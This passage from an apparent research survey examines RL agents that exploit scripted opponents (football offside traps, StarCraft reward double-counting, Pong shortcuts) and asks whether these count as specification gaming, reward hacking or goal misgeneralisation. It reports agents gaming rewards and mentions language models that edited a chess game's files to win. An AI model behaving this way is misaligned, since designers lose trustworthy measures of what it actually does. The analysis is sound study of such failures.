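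Language models can adapt without changes to the network. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to play three games against the same opponent, writing notes on its mistakes after each game. The training concentrated on the result of the final game. At tic-tac-toe, the model succeeded in 67% of final games against a search program, compared with 41% for a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. It also drew every game against a stronger version of the program, which it had not met before. This is encouraging, but a stronger version of a familiar opponent is a fairly easy test of adaptation.

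### Recognising opponents during a game

SLICR trains a policy to infer its opponent's strategy from what it has observed so far in the game, without further learning steps. During training, the policy learns to reconstruct the opponent's observations and actions and to predict the opponent's next moves. The reward comes from a logical formula that describes the goal, and a filter removes experience against opponents that move at random.

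Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested SLICR on short football drills and an extended version of SMAC-HARD, the StarCraft benchmark with varied enemies. They also trained a simpler version that learns one policy for all opponents without trying to recognise them. "Unseen" opponents did not appear in training. The table gives medians over ten runs, in wins or goals per 100 games.

| Task | SLICR, seen | SLICR, unseen | One policy, seen | One policy, unseen |
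|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines against 3 | 99 | 89 | 96 | 87 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 100 | 86 | 98 | 87 |
| Football: run to score | 47 | 37 | 12 | 14 |
| Football: run to score past two defenders | 40 | 44 | 24 | 12 |

In StarCraft, the single policy did almost as well as the full system, so training against varied opponents may be enough there. But in football, recognising the opponent roughly tripled the number of goals scored against unseen teams.

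LIAM, an older method for modelling opponents, did much worse than SLICR. On the map with three Stalkers against three Zealots, LIAM rarely beat unseen opponents, while SLICR won about 90% of battles at its best. Some of that lead may come from the reward, because replacing SLICR's logical formula with a more conventional reward lowered its win rate by up to 35 percentage points on the same map. All the StarCraft opponents came from three learning algorithms and the built-in AI, so the unseen ones may have been fairly similar to the rest.

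### Self-play and fixed opponents for language models

Two studies of language models reach nearly opposite conclusions about training against a fixed opponent. In both, the opponent was a frozen language model rather than a script.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny poker game and a negotiation game. One model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training against a fixed model, either Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, produced smaller gains that levelled off, and training against a player that moves at random failed.

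Liu and colleagues argue that the fixed opponents stopped being useful once the learner had found ways to exploit them. As evidence, they report that the learner's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning 51% to 52% of its games against a slightly earlier copy of itself. This evidence is inconclusive because the win rate against Gemini would rise whether the learner was exploiting Gemini or playing better, and a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self.

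Results against an opponent not used in training are more informative. The self-play model won 59.5% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 18.7% before training. But an instruction-tuned model without this game training won 57.6%, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to follow instructions and reason in the required format.

Training against a fixed opponent worked better in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's games divide four to six players into a majority and a hidden team that tries to avoid discovery. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated winning players and then trained on three games. In the most successful version, it controlled one player, with frozen copies of itself as teammates and a much larger model, Gemma-3-27B, as the opposing team. Its win rate against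 Gemma rose from 57% to 81% on those games and from 40% to 54% on three new ones.

Self-play kept pace at first, reaching 69% on the training games after 40 updates without ever facing Gemma. At around 90 updates it collapsed, and the model began producing text until it hit the length limit. The same thing happened when the researchers restarted it. This shows that self-play can be unstable, but gives little evidence of how well a stable version would have done. To prevent a similar collapse, Liu and colleagues had to correct for the two players' different chances of winning.

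The policy trained against Gemma had also partly specialised in beating that model. He et al. tested the policy against another model, Qwen3.8-27B, and separated the results by team.

| Team controlled by the policy | Opponent | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma (used in training) | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8 (unseen) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma (used in training) | 51.9% | 74.4% |
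| Hidden | Qwen3.8 (unseen) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority's improvement carried over completely. The majority had learned to share information and coordinate votes, which helps against almost any opponent. The hidden team's improvement disappeared, which suggests that it had learned what fooled Gemma specifically. Averaging the two teams' results would have hidden this difference. The researchers suggest training against a more diverse pool of opponents, but have not yet tried it.

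### What the protection costs

Most of these methods take more computation than finding a best response. In the simplified poker game, finding a best response takes time proportional to the size of the game. Finding a restricted Nash response requires repeatedly improving both sides, which took up to a day on an ordinary processor in 2007. Games too large to solve this way require training a second learner. Computing the Nash mixtures of St-Pierre and colleagues requires a game between every pair of policies, so 100 variants on each side require 10,000 games. Self-play with language models takes a lot of computation even on very simple games. Each SPIRAL run with a 4-billion-parameter model used eight high-end graphics processors for about 25 hours.

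Varied opponents also make the task harder to learn, as they did for the StarCraft teams whose enemy switched between two targeting rules. Designers may have to accept a lower score against each opponent, at least until the policy has trained for longer.

Whether to protect a policy against exploitation depends on who it will play. If it will only ever face one unchanging script, a best response is the right choice, because protection would just reduce its winnings. If opponents may study the policy and change their play, putting even a small weight on the worst case can prevent very large losses, as it did in poker.

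Even training against many opponents cannot correct a weakness that none of them exposes. Searches such as MADRID, which found positions that TiZero played badly, can reveal some of these weaknesses after training. The designer can then add the positions found, or an opponent that leads to them, to the next round of training.

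## What the cases share and whether they are specification gaming

In all the main cases so far, a policy or program scored well in a way its designers had not planned. The table compares nine of these cases and lists the specification gap for each in its second column.

| Case | Where the gap lay | Legal in the game? | How people found it | Result with a different opponent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
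| Football: offside trap | Script has no rule to stay onside | Yes | Replays | Rated 1048 in a league, against 1000 for the script | Self-play opponents |
| Pommerman: trap beside a bomb | Script's rules for approaching enemies and laying bombs | Yes | Watching games | Said to fail, no figures | Opponents that lay no bombs |
| Pong: watching the paddle | Script's paddle gives away the ball's height | Yes | Readable decision tree | Five of six standard algorithms lost heavily | Opponent deleted from the inputs |
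| StarCraft: hiding from the march | Script follows a single order | Yes | Unknown | Not measured for this tactic | Varied scripts |
| StarCraft: letting shields recover | Reward formula pays twice for the same shield | Yes | Unknown | Untested | Patch by the designers |
| StarCraft: leaving the area | Software hands units to the game's AI | Rules don't cover it | Watching battles | Untested | New boundary logic |
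| Football: handing players back | Software offers an action that does this | Rules don't cover it | Designers noticed the habit | Untested | Action removed |
| Tic-tac-toe: distant stone | Rival programs run out of memory | Yes | Unknown | Untested | None reported |
| Chess: editing the game's files | Software gives access to the files | No | A test built to look for it | Untested | None reported |

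The training score did not expose any of these exploits, and in StarCraft it even looked like progress.

The column on different opponents contains little direct evidence. Researchers tested policies that probably relied on the exploit against other opponents only in the offside and Pong cases. Shang and colleagues write that their football agent dominated the built-in team but was "extremely fragile against other agents", which fits its league rating. In the other cases, the claim that the policy would fail against different opponents is mostly an inference from how the exploit works.

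The rules of a game are a poor guide to which behaviours a designer wants. Letting an enemy's shields recover breaks no rule of StarCraft, but the designers still removed the incentive for it.

### Two objectives

Let J(π, σ) be the average score of policy π against script σ. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π, σ)

The designer usually wants the policy that maximises

Σ_τ w(τ) J(π, τ)

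Here τ stands for each opponent that matters, and w(τ) is that opponent's share of the games, so the shares add up to 1. The reward can be right in both formulas, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The formulas differ only in the opponents. The script is therefore as much a part of the specification as the reward, and a designer can get it wrong even when the reward is right.

The Pommerman agents that Weil and colleagues tested show how much an agent's overall win rate can depend on the share of games against each opponent. An agent that learned only from recorded games won 78% of its games against each of two versions of the script. Reinforcement learning against one version raised the win rate against it to 94%, but the resulting agent won only 65% against the other. If the version used in training makes up a share w of the games that matter, this agent wins 65 + 29w percent overall,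 which is below 78% when w is less than about 45%. With equal shares, the extra training helps slightly. The win rates are too noisy for the 45% to be exact, but which agent is better can clearly change with the designer's priorities.

Designers rarely write these shares down, but a public league is one way to estimate the second objective without them. Song and colleagues set one up for the football simulator and report 372 five-a-side agents and 24,520 matches. Entrants can download replays to study their agents' weaknesses. The average score in such a league is a good estimate only if the other entrants resemble the opponents the designer cares about.

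The formulas don't cover every row of the table. When StarCraft agents let shields recover, the fault is in J, because the score counts the same damage twice. When they leave the area, the score and the opponent can both be correct, but the policy is no longer doing the fighting. In all nine cases, the score depends on everything in the implemented task, including parts the designer never thought of as instructions.

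### The case for the label

Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming covers the training environment as well as the reward. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and argue that such assumptions are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

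The offside trap fits this account well. The football researchers presumably assumed that a team would have to defend to beat the script, but nobody wrote that assumption down, and it was false.

Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They divide it by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment, and say the boundary is fuzzy because the two jointly specify the task. Their takeaways list scripted subsystems such as game AIs among the things agents exploit. But the example they have in mind is the StarCraft team that handed its units over, so the collection doesn't directly settle whether beating a script through its own mistakes counts as specification gaming.

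Whether these exploits count as specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted. Shang and colleagues wanted to compare networks on tasks that require cooperation. Gao and colleagues wanted their Pommerman agent to learn "true 'killing' skills" that did not rely on a flaw in its opponent. In both cases, the exploit interfered with that aim. Gao and colleagues stated their aim after they knew about the exploit, so hindsight may have shaped it, but they needed an agent for a competition, and one that never lays a bomb would have been poorly suited to that.

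### The case against it

Exploiting an opponent's weakness is normally called good play. A chess player who knows that an opponent is bad at endgames will try to reach one. Peng and colleagues, who also trained Pommerman agents, list luring an opponent into dying by its own bomb among the "advanced skills" their agent can learn. Gao and colleagues describe a similar tactic as exploiting a flaw. The disagreement is mostly about what else the agent could do.

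One can also object that if the benchmark is to beat the built-in team, a best response to that team does what the researchers asked. Krakovna and colleagues accept a version of this. They write that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent solves the game through a loophole, and that specification gaming is even a good sign because the algorithm has found a new way to reach its objective.

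Researchers also use benchmark scores to choose between methods, and an exploit can mislead them when they do. The plainer football network's higher score fairly measured how well it had learned the task as written, but it was a bad reason to prefer that network for harder versions of the game.

Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell a clever tactic from a loophole, and they place unexpected solutions on a spectrum between the two. Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol, is at the clever end. The example at the other end is a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over.

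Dharna and colleagues recount an earlier hide-and-seek experiment in which a single training run produced both intended and unintended tactics. Two teams of simulated agents learned by playing each other. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, as the experimenters had hoped. The seekers later learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible only because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Both tactics came from the same reward and learning algorithm, and they differ only in whether they fit the experimenters' idea of a sensible game.

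### Separating the two kinds of case

Part of this dispute goes away if we assume the policy will only ever face its training opponent. Letting shields recover would still be a failure, because the team delays winning to collect more reward. Handing the units to the game's AI would also be a failure, because the researchers wanted to train a team that could fight. Both cases count as specification gaming whatever one thinks about other opponents.

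If the scripted opponent is the only opponent, there is little wrong with the offside trap or the Pommerman trap as a way to win. Calling them specification gaming assumes that the designer wanted a policy that plays well in general. The researchers in both cases did want that, so the label seems fair, but the fault lies in their choice of opponent.

The Pong agent is a weaker example of specification gaming. Delfosse and colleagues describe the intended goal as catching the ball and returning it past the opponent. In the ordinary game their agent did this, though it relied on the wrong cue. It fell short of that goal only when the opponent changed, whereas the football team avoided defending even while it was winning.

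Behavior that fails against a new opponent is an exploit only if it helped the policy get its score in training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes positions in which a player controlled by TiZero, a strong football agent, sprints aimlessly back and forth with the ball. There is no sign that this ever earned TiZero any reward in training.

### Overfitting

Song and colleagues describe the effect of training against a fixed opponent as overfitting. That term describes the result accurately but is less useful for explaining the cause.

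Overfitting in statistics comes from a limited sample, and more data from the same source usually fixes it. Training on more matches against the football script would not remove the offside trap, because the trap works in new matches too. For the same reason, testing the policy on held-out matches against that script would show no drop in performance. The term "overfitting" applies here only if we count opponents instead of matches. The training sample then has a size of one, however many millions of frames the policy has played.

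The same is true of Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues use the more specific term "shortcut learning", which also indicates the cause. The offside trap fits that term less well, because the learned team did not mistake one thing for another, and luring attackers offside does win the ball from a team that runs offside.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was correct throughout, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

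Learning the wrong goal differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, and from a badly specified reward. A policy that exploits a bad reward still scores highly on it, while a policy that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on the original reward once the environment changes.

Pong meets part of this definition because the reward was right, yet most of the standard algorithms scored badly when the opponent stood still between shots. Delfosse and colleagues use a similar term, "goal misalignment". But the policy must also competently pursue some other goal, such as keeping level with the opponent's paddle. One could test this by measuring how closely the learner's paddle stays level with the motionless one. Close tracking would support applying the definition, while erratic movement would suggest a failure of capability.

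Even close tracking would leave some doubt, because a policy that uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is may have the right goal and a bad estimate. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capability with understanding how the environment works, and goals with understanding the reward, so on that reading a bad estimate of the ball's position is a failure of capability. "Shortcut" is the safer word because it doesn't require deciding what the policy's goal is.

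The description fits the offside trap less well. It is simpler to say that the team had learned a tactic for scoring and not conceding, and that the tactic stopped working, though one could also say that the team had learned the goal of standing in the opponents' half. Langosco and colleagues say that systems with several agents do not fit naturally into their formal framework. The StarCraft teams that saw only the clock are a plain failure of capability. They had memorised a timetable, as Langosco and colleagues expect when the training environment varies too little.

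In their experiments, CoinRun generated new obstacles for every level, but the agent still ignored the coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. Training against one script resembles training with a fixed coin, because positions and scores vary from match to match but the opponent's rules never do. However, such a small amount of variation isn't always enough. In a maze game, the researchers placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in one corner, and the agent still headed for the corner unless the region used in training was quite large.

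### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true reward in a single environment. Let J₁(π) be the average total that policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) the total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

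The definition is met when changing from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The recovering shields fit this directly, since both rewards can apply to the same battle. The offside trap does not fit, because the definition keeps the environment fixed. A new opponent changes the environment, since the opponent's moves help decide what happens next.

The definition can still be applied by treating the two objectives from earlier in this section as two rewards in one environment. Suppose an opponent is drawn at random for each game, and the policy is not told which one. The true reward counts every game, and the proxy counts only the games against the script.

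Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot that cleans three rooms, and the same arithmetic applies to opponents. Suppose three opponents matter equally, and a policy either beats or loses to each. If training uses only one of them, a policy that beats only that opponent ranks above a policy that beats the other two, even though the designer would prefer the second policy. If training uses two, this reversal can't happen, because a policy that beats more of the training opponents can lose at most that lead on the one left out, so it does at least as well overall. With more opponents, the designer can still safely leave out one, but leaving out two makes a reversal possible.

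Almost no real training setup comes that close to covering the opponents that matter, so almost all are hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards in general. Over the set of all policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one ranks all policies equally. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable reward need not lead to any hacking. So a designer who knows that training against a script is hackable still knows very little about whether something will go wrong.

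*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a different test, which compares the trained policy with a base policy. In one of its examples the proxy is the average speed of traffic, the true reward depends on commuting times, and the base policy is typical human driving. Training counts as reward hacking if the result is worse than the base policy by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

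J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref)

where r is the true reward, π* the best policy under the proxy and π_ref the base policy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which rules out proxies that nobody would sensibly have chosen.

This test is easier to apply to trained agents, but its result depends heavily on the choice of base policy. If league ratings stand in for the true reward in football, the agent trained against the script counts as having hacked its reward when the base policy is either self-play opponent, but not when it is the script itself, which rated 48 points lower than the agent.

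In Pong, too, the answer depends on which opponents matter. Suppose the base policy is to play as the unpractised people tested by Blüml and colleagues did. If the ordinary opponent and the one that stands still between shots matter equally, the PPO agent does much better than these people, averaging 1.5 points to their −13.5. If only the opponent that stands still matters, the agent scores three points lower than they do, a difference that could be due to chance.

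The Pommerman agents described earlier fit better. The agent that learned from recorded games is a natural base policy, because reinforcement learning started from it. If the designer cares mainly about the original script, the extra training made the agent worse.

### Failures between several agents

The definitions so far concern the learner and its designer. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, examines what agents do to each other. In what Manheim calls adversarial optimisation, a victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can affect the system, so the opponent can pick out the situations that the victim handles badly. In one real example, an electricity market set prices by a known formula, and the energy company Enron could legally raise its profits by planning maintenance around it.

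This describes the offside trap well. The football script is the victim, and its rules do not account for defenders running upfield to catch its forwards offside. SimpleAgent's rules in Pommerman have a similar gap. Manheim describes an opponent that selects such situations intentionally. A learning algorithm does not do this intentionally, but its trial and error has the same effect.

The drawback of Manheim's scheme is that it attributes the failure to the script, while the designer is worried about the policy and does not mind if the script loses. The scheme also covers failures of the policy if the roles change, because a new opponent can exploit a policy that has stopped learning.

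Pong is closer to another of Manheim's categories, input spoofing, in which an opponent feeds false evidence to its victim. A policy that reads the ball's position from the other paddle is vulnerable because an opponent could mislead it just by moving that paddle elsewhere. The Neuwirth and Riley script that wandered at random between shots did this, though no one intended it as an attack. A third category, goal co-option, covers an opponent that controls the system its victim runs on, as the language models did when they edited a chess game's files.

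No single description is best for every case. The recovering shields case is reward hacking by any of the definitions. The offside trap is adversarial optimisation against the script, and it is also specification gaming if the designer wanted general play. The Pong policy learned a shortcut, but it is still unclear whether it also learned the wrong goal.

### What an exploit tells a designer

An exploit can reveal a specific missing rule. The offside trap showed that the football script needed a rule to hold its forwards back, which a programmer could write. An exploit can also expose an untested assumption, such as that a learner in Pong would have to watch the ball. Finding these flaws requires no extra training, since someone only has to look at how the policy plays.

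An exploit doesn't show whether the script has other flaws. Once a policy wins nearly every match, as most of the learned five-a-side football teams did, it can gain hardly any more reward, so training does little to uncover any remaining flaws.

A flaw can also stay hidden because the learner is too weak to find it. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for NetHack, a dungeon game, whose task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate. It had learned to eat a yellow mould on the first level instead of descending. This made it hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing their appearance, and when one happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Earlier agents had used the same software without finding this flaw.

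A learner may also leave a flaw unexploited because it already has a better option. Dharna and colleagues also describe agents for the building game Minecraft whose training started from recordings of human play. One agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward counted this as success. Another agent, which started from recordings of only the first few minutes of play, did not learn to use the glitch, apparently because it already knew how to make the basic tools properly. The glitch was present for both agents, but a designer who had trained only the second would not have found out about it.

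Fixing one flaw often leads agents to exploit another. In an early version of the hide-and-seek game, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. After the designers closed off the playing area, the agents found the box-surfing trick and a way to push ramps out through the new walls. The number of exploits found and fixed is therefore a poor guide to how many remain.

A designer who wants to find more of these exploits can search for variety as well as a high score. Batra and colleagues did this with a simulated walking robot, in another of the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected. They rewarded the robot for new ways of moving, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell over. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move with both feet off the ground nearly all the time, but it did so by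 falling over at once and pushing itself along on its hips. The same approach should work on a scripted opponent. A designer could reward a set of policies for beating it in different ways and watch how each of them wins. With the offside rule switched off, for example, new football policies would have to find another weakness in the script or learn to defend.
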